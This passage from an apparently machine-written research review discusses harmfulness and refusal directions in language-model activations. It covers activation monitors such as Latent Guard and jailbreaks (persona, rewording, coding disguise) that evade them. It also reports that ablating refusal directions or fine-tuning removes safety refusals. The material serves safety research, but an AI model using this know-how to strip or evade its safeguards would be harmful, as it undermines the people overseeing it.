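$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

If the activations reflect harm, $s$ should be high for harmful instructions that the model answered and low for harmless ones that it refused. If they reflect refusal, the reverse should be true.

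Zhao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes (harmful prompts they accepted and harmless prompts they refused) grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's behaviour at the final prompt token. They also checked the other closing tokens and several tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

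Zhao and colleagues point out a gap in this evidence. By the final prompt token, the model may have misclassified the harmfulness of the requests it handles wrongly. The clusters at that token could then still reflect harmfulness, according to the model's own classification. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. Adding the refusal direction does the same, so counting refusals can't show whether the two directions play different roles.

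### The reply inversion task

To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harm and refusal pull the answer in opposite directions. They put each request inside a question about it. The model had to judge whether the request could cause harm, and answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake the right answer is "No", a word typical of refusals. For a request to make a bomb it is "Certainly", a word typical of compliance. The slides for their talk at the NeurIPS conference show these results:

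| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The row for harmless requests is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer would also stay at "No" if the intervention had no effect. The row for harmful requests is stronger evidence, because adding a direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The refusal direction may still partly represent harm. If it pushed the answer three units towards "No" through its effect on wording and one unit towards "Certainly" through a harm component, the answer would still change to "No".

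In a comment on the authors' online summary of the paper, a reader called jamies objected to the word "refusal" in this experiment. A true refusal would mean declining to answer the question, and "No" is an answer. If steering with the refusal direction mostly produces "No", that might count against the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

One of the authors confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this task was the rate of "No" answers. The author wrote that the name "refusal direction" describes a function, and that the direction may work at a shallow level by bringing out words that express refusal. jamies then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The author said the steered model could sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give an answer similar to "No".

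In a new format where "No" is an ordinary answer, such as a form or a classification task, adding the refusal direction might produce wrong answers instead of refusals. Counting how often the model answers "No" would not distinguish the two.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply inversion test on newer models. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which matched the length of the steering vectors and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed no judgements and pushed the replies towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore weaker in Llama 3.1 than in Qwen2.5.

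### Latent Guard

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, that representation can be used to detect harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by how close its activation is to the harmful and harmless clusters. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model Meta trained to moderate content. The test cases included successful jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates.

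The largest reported gap was on persuasion prompts, which argue for the harmful request instead of disguising it. With Qwen2 as the host model, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8%. These prompts were all harmful, so the figures measure recall, not false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, but these are not typical of everyday traffic.

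Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions, as an attacker with access to the weights might do, changed their behaviour but left their internal harm signal largely the same. A detector based on refusal would have little to detect in such a model.

On plain prompts, Latent Guard performs less well than the best dedicated classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested four detectors on the same set of harmful and harmless requests:

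| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

Latent Guard's advantage over Llama Guard 3 on persuasion prompts therefore doesn't extend to straightforward requests.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether the harmfulness representation is independent of refusal. The study uses prompts that some models refuse and others answer. The prompt's harmfulness is the same for each model but the behaviour differs, so the study can compare a probe's score with each. At the end of the instruction, the representation was largely independent of the model's refusals, as Zhao and colleagues had claimed.

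But the signal degraded on unfamiliar data. A TF-IDF classifier, which scores a text by its words and gives rare words more weight, ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model tested. Better probes on the same activations did about as well as classifiers that used sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text. So a harm detector can be independent of refusal and still be unreliable on unfamiliar data, since even a detector that responded only to vocabulary would pass any test of independence from the model's behaviour.

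### A refusal vector built only from harmful prompts

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, approached the problem from the other side by trying to remove harm from the refusal direction. Their method steers a model towards refusals that also offer a safe alternative. To compute the refusal vector, they used only harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation of those the model answered from the average of those it refused:

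$$v_{\text{ref}} = \mu_{\text{refused harmful}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}$$

In the formula for shortcuts, a feature that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Here the unwanted feature is harm, and every prompt in both sets is harmful. But harm may not cancel completely, because models tend to refuse the more blatant requests, so the refused set may be more harmful on average.

ALTSTEER intervenes when the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation at the final prompt token, averaged over all layers, is positive. This gate flagged 76.5% of harmful inputs in Llama 3.1 8B and 80.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. Of the inputs it flagged, 95.9% were harmful in Llama and 98.9% in Qwen. Together with the reported accuracies, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 2% for Llama and 0.6% for Qwen.

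For Qwen, the gate's accuracy depended heavily on which layers it used. With only the steering layer, it flagged almost every input, harmful or not. With only the last layer, it was 93.1% accurate, slightly better than the 92.0% from averaging over all layers. A baseline shift at the steering layer would explain the failure there, since the threshold of zero assumes that harmless inputs have negative scores. Averaging makes the gate less dependent on the offset at any one layer, and it gave the fewest false alarms.

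Kwon and colleagues also compared their refusal-based gate with Latent Guard on datasets not used to build either. Latent Guard placed many harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench on the harmless side, while the gate separated them more cleanly from mathematics questions. They built both signals from MaliciousInstruct and Alpaca for this comparison, so the results don't isolate the benefit of using only harmful prompts.

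This result conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that a model's internal representation of harm is more robust than its decision to refuse. The conflict arises partly because the detectors serve different purposes. A gate for steering must not trigger on mathematics questions, and a refusal signal meets that requirement well. But a refusal signal is weakest on harmful requests that the model is about to answer, the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

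### Detecting harm after refusal has gone

Abliterated models offer another way to test the separation. If harm and refusal shared one direction, removing it from the weights should also impair harm detection. Llorente-Saguer compared three versions of a model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3): the base model before chat training, the chat model, and an abliterated version of the chat model. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

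For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The activations came from the user's text without a chat template, because base models don't have one. The method max-pooled the activations, taking the maximum of each entry over all tokens. It then adjusted the direction to rank as many harmful prompts as possible above harmless ones.

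The direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 79.7% at 1% false positives, compared with 0.975 and 70.6% for the plain difference in means. The abliterated models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of the chat models', so removing refusal from the weights barely affected the detection of harm.

The results for base models also suggest that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Within each family, the AUROC varied by at most 0.013 across the three versions, so the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts exists before a model learns to refuse. But Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction forms mostly during chat training. In OLMo-3, the direction computed from the same contrast in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction.

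Chat training can change how a model encodes harm. In three model families, the harm direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and chat models, and the base model's direction still worked well in the chat model. In Gemma 3, it rotated by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat model.

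The directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts in other datasets. Against harmless Alpaca prompts, the average AUROC was 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. Against XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the averages were 0.979 and 0.975, respectively. But every prompt was a single, cleanly written English request. Llorente-Saguer did not test jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations or other languages, and says the method is most likely to fail on adversarial input.

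Even with clean prompts, final punctuation could have confounded the experiment. The AdvBench prompts all ended in a full stop and the Alpaca prompts almost never did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before computing anything. The risk is greatest at the last instruction token, which Zhao and colleagues used for their harmfulness direction, because the full stop would be the token whose activation is averaged.

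### Why an angle does not settle the question

Llorente-Saguer also computed a direction in each chat model at the final prompt token, as Arditi and colleagues had done. It was about 73 degrees from the direction computed by max-pooling over the text. The two calculations used the same prompts and layer, and differed mainly in which token positions they included.

A large angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions can arise even if the model has only one of the two concepts. Suppose the model represents harm along axis A while it processes the user's text, and attention later copies the same signal to a perpendicular axis B at the final prompt token. The directions computed at the two positions would then be at right angles, although the model represents only harm.

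Researchers can also mistake two separate signals for one. Suppose that harm adds (1, 0) to an activation and refusal adds (0, 1). If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the extraction set and answers every harmless one, the difference in means between the two groups is (1, 1). A "harm" direction and a "refusal" direction computed from this set will both be (1, 1), so the angle between them will be zero.

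In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the similarity between the harm and refusal directions depends heavily on how they are computed. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the model's harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction computed further downstream. When both directions came from the last instruction token and from overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson treats the higher figure as close to a tautology.

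Whether a cosine counts as small depends on the token position. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.1 would be well above chance. But activations at the final prompt token vary along far fewer dimensions, and Reblitz-Richardson estimated that chance alone produces cosines of up to about 0.4 between pairs of directions at that token in OLMo-3.

Removing a direction and refitting the detector is more informative than measuring the angle between two directions. When Llorente-Saguer removed the final-token direction, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the final-token detector but changed by at most 0.02 for the max-pooled detector, so the max-pooled detector didn't need that direction. But each direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the activations used to find the other, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Llorente-Saguer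 concludes that these measurements can't be used to determine whether the directions are two features or two views of one feature.

On plain prompts, directions fitted at the final prompt token caught 90.8% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives, compared with 81.3% for max-pooling in the same four models. This is expected when the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, because the refusal signal then adds to the harm signal. Attacks spread over several turns seem to reverse the order. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that directions from the last instruction token separated harmful from harmless inputs better in most settings than directions from after the instruction, and it describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct".

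To show that a model uses two signals differently, researchers have to change one and observe the effect on the model's judgements and refusals. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, applied several intervention methods to four model families and found that the methods gave conflicting results about causation. They also trained a probe to predict from the prompt alone whether Llama's response would be unsafe. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 and could distinguish safe from unsafe responses even when all the requests were harmful. A detector of harm alone could not do that reliably, so the activations must also contain information about what the model will do.

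### What the refusal decision depends on

The harm and refusal signals can be separate but still linked, for example if the harm signal affects whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 7B with 42 pairs of similarly worded requests that differed in harmfulness, such as one to embezzle an employer's funds and one to manage them honestly. The experiment swapped part of the activations between the two requests in each pair, then measured how far the model moved towards or away from refusal and how much its moral judgement of the request changed.

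Each partial exchange covered $k$ directions from a moral subspace, a set of directions computed from texts with and without moral content. The table shows what fraction of a complete exchange's effect each partial exchange reproduced.

| Directions exchanged | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

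Exchanging more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Exchanging the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, as much as exchanging any larger part of the moral subspace. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and little on the model's wider moral knowledge. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral subspace, so this signal is only one influence on refusal.

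The sample was small, and Reblitz-Richardson's estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded series, so it is an unusual model for studying refusal.

Other model families gave different results:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59. Refusal in this model uses much broader moral information.
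- In Qwen2.5 7B, the subspace accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal and the harm direction for 0.38. With 19 pairs, the experiment could not show whether refusal and judgement differ.
- In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction correlates with harm, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the exchange experiment. Text inserted into the model's reasoning could reverse its decisions, turning all 7 harmless requests into refusals and 6 of 10 refusals into compliance.

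Removing the refusal direction (ablation) showed the same difference between Llama and OLMo-3. In OLMo-3, it ended all refusals and barely changed the accuracy of moral judgements. In Llama, it lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. An edit that only removes refusals in one model family may therefore damage moral judgement in another.

### How jailbreaks affect the two directions

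If a model represents harmfulness and refusal partly separately, a jailbreak can succeed by changing either one. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless conversations to compute the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt.

In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and close to perpendicular in the late layers. Whether a study finds one direction or two could therefore depend on which layers it examines.

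Chua and colleagues projected three kinds of successful jailbreaks onto the harm and refusal directions at layer 27. They also computed a version of each direction from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | present | suppressed | both strong |
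| Automatic rewording of the request | suppressed | present | both strong |
| Disguising the request as a coding task | suppressed | suppressed | both moderate |

A monitor based on the harmfulness direction would probably catch the persona prompts, but neither direction would reveal the coding disguise. The reworded requests activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered them, so a high projection on that direction was not enough to cause a refusal.

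Chua and colleagues interpret the signals during the answer as evidence that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even when it didn't recognise the request as harmful. The answer also adds new evidence of harm, because the model processes the harmful text as it writes. Answers to disguised requests are often in ordinary prose, which makes them more similar to the extraction set than the requests were. Answers in code are still unlike that set, which may be why the signals were weaker for them.

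### Training the two directions to move together

Chua and colleagues then tried to close the gap between recognition and refusal. Their method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), fine-tunes the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions and harmless prompts activate neither. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, each measured at its own token, the losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

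$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

On harmful prompts, the loss is zero only when both cosines reach the margin $m$. HARC applies the same losses during the answer. Other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The loss never compares the two cosines, so any coupling between them comes from training that raises or lowers both on the same prompts. After training, the directions themselves had become more similar in the layers that HARC targeted.

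The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first column of results averages four kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Successful coding disguises (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
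| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

HARC reduced both jailbreaks and over-refusal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced one but increased the other. HARC did little against harmful requests disguised as coding tasks. Training moved the model's representations of persona prompts and reworded requests into the region of plainly harmful prompts, but left those of the disguised coding requests among the harmless ones.

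Chua and colleagues attribute this failure to a weak training signal when an activation is nearly perpendicular to both directions. The cosine formula doesn't support that explanation, because the gradient of $\cos\theta$ with respect to the activation $x$ has length $\sin\theta / \lVert x \rVert$, which is greatest at a right angle. A simpler explanation is that HARC trained on a general collection of harmful prompts, and its effect carried over only to attacks that still produced some harmfulness or refusal signal in the model's activations. Chua and colleagues themselves suggest adding disguised requests to the extraction set.

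An attacker with access to the weights could also undo the training with only about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

### One direction, two, or a coupled pair

Each account of the model's internals makes different predictions for an unfamiliar harmful request that the model answers and an unfamiliar harmless request that it refuses.

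| Account | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused | Use of a separate harm probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | harm signal low | harm signal high | none, because it fails when refusal fails |
| Two independent directions | harm signal may be high or low | harm signal may be high or low | can catch errors in both directions |
| Two directions trained to move together | harm signal usually low | harm signal usually high | small, because most recognised harm already leads to refusal |

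The evidence is hard to reconcile with harmfulness and refusal sharing a single direction. At the last instruction token, activations for prompts the models handled wrongly clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, not by whether the model refused. Harm detection persisted after both abliteration and fine-tuning attacks, and persona jailbreaks suppressed refusal without removing the harm signal. The single-direction account fits best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and on plain prompts, where harm and refusal nearly always occur together.

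The evidence agrees better with an intermediate account than with either extreme. In this account, harm has its own representation and is one of several inputs to the refusal decision, and how much refusal depends on harm varies between models. The harm and refusal signals are not fully independent, because adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse, and exchanging the harm signal between requests changes refusal in OLMo-3.

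Under this account, a harm probe has a limited advantage on unfamiliar inputs. It can catch a request when the new format disrupts only the step from recognition to refusal, but it fails when the format disrupts recognition itself, as the coding disguises did. A harmfulness direction is also computed from an extraction set, so shortcut features, baseline shifts and different encodings affect it just as they affect a refusal direction. The tests in which Latent Guard performed worse than a word-based classifier suggest that these problems can outweigh the benefit of being independent of refusal.

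Coupling ties refusal more closely to the harm the model recognises, but it makes failures harder to monitor. Before training, a high harm score on an answered request is a sign that the safeguard has failed. After successful coupling, the model refuses most requests with a high harm score, and the harmful requests it still answers tend to score low on both the harm and refusal directions. A new kind of input that raises harm scores for all requests could also make the model refuse harmless ones. HARC lowered over-refusal on XSTest, but XSTest consists of short text prompts, and Chua and colleagues left images to future work.

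To find out which explanation fits a new kind of input, researchers would need to record the harm score, the refusal score and the model's answer for harmful and harmless examples of that kind. If the harm score still separates the examples when the model answers all of them, only the link to refusal has failed. If neither score separates them, fitting a new probe can help show whether the model encodes harmfulness differently or not at all.

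## Does one direction cover other languages, other reasons to refuse and written reasoning?

Translating a request replaces every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a demanding test of whether a refusal direction depends on wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ran this test in 14 languages and found that the direction transfers well. The evidence is more mixed for refusals unrelated to harm and for models that reason in writing before they answer.

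### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the English prompts from Arditi and colleagues into German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They computed directions with the 2024 method, leaving out harmful prompts that the model was likely to answer. To test the directions, they gave each model 572 harmful prompts per language, translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard to classify whether the model had complied.

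Even before any intervention, the models refused less reliably in some languages than in others. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that three of the models answered.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
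| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Ablating the English direction made the models answer far more harmful prompts in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as widely. Ablating any of the three brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language that the models had previously handled safely. In Yoruba, ablating the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, removing about 70% of its refusals.

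Adding the English direction also induced refusal in other languages. It cut Gemma's compliance to 0% in most of them, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly, except in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. A difference in means can capture refusal only if the prompts trigger it.

Wang and colleagues argue that refusal directions run roughly parallel across languages, but that models refuse less reliably in some languages because harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Chinese and Thai scored between 0.22 and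 0.24.

Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's, yet Llama answered 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Qwen shows the same mismatch. A baseline shift could explain it. If Yoruba moves every activation towards the harmless side, the harmful and harmless groups can stay distinct while the harmful one falls short of the level that triggers a refusal. The silhouette score wouldn't show this, because it measures separation in all dimensions, not position along the refusal direction. Translation errors may also contribute by removing the harmful meaning from some prompts. When Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English, the Yoruba versions had a similarity of 72 to the originals, compared with 82 to 91 for the other languages they checked.

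These experiments concern steering only, so they don't show that a detector with a threshold set on English prompts would work in Yoruba.

### Eleven reasons to refuse

Chat models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible or unclear. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B model. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover other grounds:

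- incomplete requests, which lack necessary information;
- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer;
- unsupported requests, which need an ability the model lacks, such as transcribing a recording;
- humanising requests, which assume that the model has a body or a personal history.

The last category is over-refusal, with prompts from XSTest.

Directions computed from different samples of one category were almost identical, with average cosines above 0.95. Cosines between categories varied widely. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, 0.80 between unsupported and indeterminate requests, 0.40 between crime and incomplete requests, and 0.13 between incomplete requests and a general set of harmful prompts from WildGuard's dataset.

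The middling values are hard to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose that the averages for two refusal categories and for the harmless pool, $a$, $b$ and $n$, lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the overall average. Then

$$\cos(a-n,\ b-n) = \frac{\lVert n\rVert^2}{\lVert a-n\rVert\,\lVert b-n\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2} = 0.5$$

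Two categories with nothing in common would therefore have a cosine of 0.5. Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, so the shared pool could produce much of the similarity they found.

The steering tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the strongest setting, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both groups. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%. Differences between directions are hidden when a model refuses nearly everything, so the table gives the percentage of prompts Gemma refused under weaker steering.

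| Direction | Strength 30, harmful | Strength 30, harmless | Strength 60, harmful | Strength 60, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 98 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| General safety | 97 | 59 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanising requests | 95 | 38 | 100 | 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 38 | 94 | 47 |

The crime direction at strength 30 gave almost the same result as the humanising direction at strength 60. The directions therefore seem to differ mainly in the strength they need, and much less in how much they affect harmless prompts.

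Refusal directions also differ in the reasons they lead the model to give. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the humanising direction, it cited its own limits in all 25 sampled refusals. Along the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88%. Llama's reasons followed the direction less closely, and even along the humanising direction it most often refused on safety grounds. To test whether the directions merely tracked subject matter, the team kept the topics of safety prompts but rewrote them as requests for something the model can't do. The direction rebuilt from these prompts raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the same prompts as unclear requests had no such effect.

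The effect of ablation differs more between categories than the effect of addition does. Removing a safety direction from Gemma ended its refusals of requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, but 34% to 45% of refusals in the four other categories remained. Joad and colleagues infer that these rely on additional components. Some may be correct answers, since a text model cannot process a recording even when its refusals are suppressed.

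The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the category. On a mixed test set, none of the 11 directions removed more than 14% of Gemma's refusals. A direction computed from 32 harmful prompts in WildGuard's dataset, selected using the dataset's refusal labels, removed 76%. Another direction from the same dataset, with prompts selected by Gemma's own behaviour, removed 2%. Directions from prompts drawn evenly across all categories removed 46% on average in Gemma, but in Qwen the figure ranged from 17% to 64% over five random draws. If ablating one direction fails to remove refusals in a category, that is therefore only weak evidence that the category has its own encoding.

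### Declining for lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave each kind of refusal its own matched control instead of using a shared pool. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on one template. In a set about finding a phone number, for example, one prompt might name a person who doesn't exist and another a real person whose number is private. Each would have a near-identical version that the model can properly answer. They tested three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further to make both kinds of refusal.

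The knowledge and safety directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along the direction halfway between them, but this adds no information beyond the cosine. For two directions with cosine $c$, that share is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 even when they are at right angles.

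Separate evidence from probes showed better transfer from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, about as well as it classified safety prompts. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached 95% to 96% on knowledge prompts but only 58% to 63% on safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The knowledge probe may have learned a feature specific to unanswerable questions, such as an unfamiliar name. Its threshold may also have been wrong for the safety prompts.

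Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In support, they found that the part of the knowledge direction not shared with the safety direction became prominent only in the last layers. In those layers, the contrast between the two directions separated words about availability and uncertainty from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

A second comparison, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), found much less overlap between the directions for ambiguous, unanswerable and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. The most effective directions had cosines of 0.16 between ambiguous and unanswerable requests, 0.19 between unanswerable and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguous and harmful requests. Cosines this small could be due to chance, according to Reblitz-Richardson's estimate for OLMo-3.

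The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Son and colleagues used the same templates for both kinds of refusal and reported the cosine from the layer where it was highest. Itai and colleagues used trivia questions for one kind and instructions for the other, and compared directions from different layers. Several of Son and colleagues' topics, such as access to personal data, are sensitive, so some of their "knowledge" prompts may have triggered safety refusals too.

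In Itai and colleagues' experiments, however, an edit meant to reduce safety refusals could also make a model invent facts. With the safety direction subtracted, Qwen3-4B named an actress for a film character who doesn't exist, although the unsteered model couldn't identify the character. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions but hardly affected its refusals of harmful ones.

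### Refusal cones and the number of directions

How can directions at large angles to one another have such similar effects? Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging and found several independent ones in the same model. They describe them as a cone, which contains every combination of some basis directions with weights that are not negative:

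$$C = \{\lambda_1 r_1 + \dots + \lambda_k r_k \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

In a refusal cone, every direction (other than zero) causes refusal when added and suppresses it when ablated.

A model can have a refusal cone even if its rule for refusing depends on only one quantity. Suppose that harmful prompts have activations of (1, 1) on two axes, A and B, that harmless prompts have (0, 0), and that the model refuses when the two values sum to more than 1.2. Ablating A leaves (0, 1), and ablating B leaves (1, 0). Both sum to 1, so the model complies. Ablating any direction between the two axes leaves an even smaller sum, and adding 1.5 units of any of these directions to a harmless prompt produces a refusal. The whole quarter-plane between A and B is therefore a refusal cone.

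Even with a cone of refusal directions, one direction can be enough to control refusal, but others may work too, and the difference in means has no special status among them. As the example shows, having several directions doesn't imply several mechanisms. A single mechanism would also explain the differences in strength that Joad and colleagues observed, because a direction at a larger angle to the one the model responds to must be applied more strongly to have the same effect.

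Directions that are interchangeable on the extraction set can still give different results on new inputs. Suppose a new kind of harmful prompt has an activation of (1.5, 0). The model refuses it, but a detector along B gives it a score of zero, and ablating B has no effect. Direction A would have worked for both detection and ablation.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured the smallest number of directions that reliably causes and suppresses a behaviour, beyond which more directions add little. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answer remained coherent. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen, three ways of computing that direction each worked, which is consistent with the idea that refusal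 directions form a cone.

They contrast this with "general" refusals, in which the model declines harmless questions because an instruction tells it to refuse everything. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals. Ablation had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent.

This doesn't establish that instructed refusal occupies more dimensions. The safety directions came from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. The general directions came from the end of a finished refusal or helpful answer, where the activations may reflect text already written instead of a decision still to be made. In Llama, the general directions also failed to suppress refusals of ordinary harmful requests, even though one direction is known to be enough for that, so the extraction may be flawed. The opposite test provides stronger evidence, because safety directions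 that suppressed refusals of harmful requests barely affected instructed refusals.

### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before its final answer. Whether it refuses or complies can be determined anywhere in this text, whereas in an ordinary chat model this must be determined by the first word of the response. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for this point in four open models: two trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, plus Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

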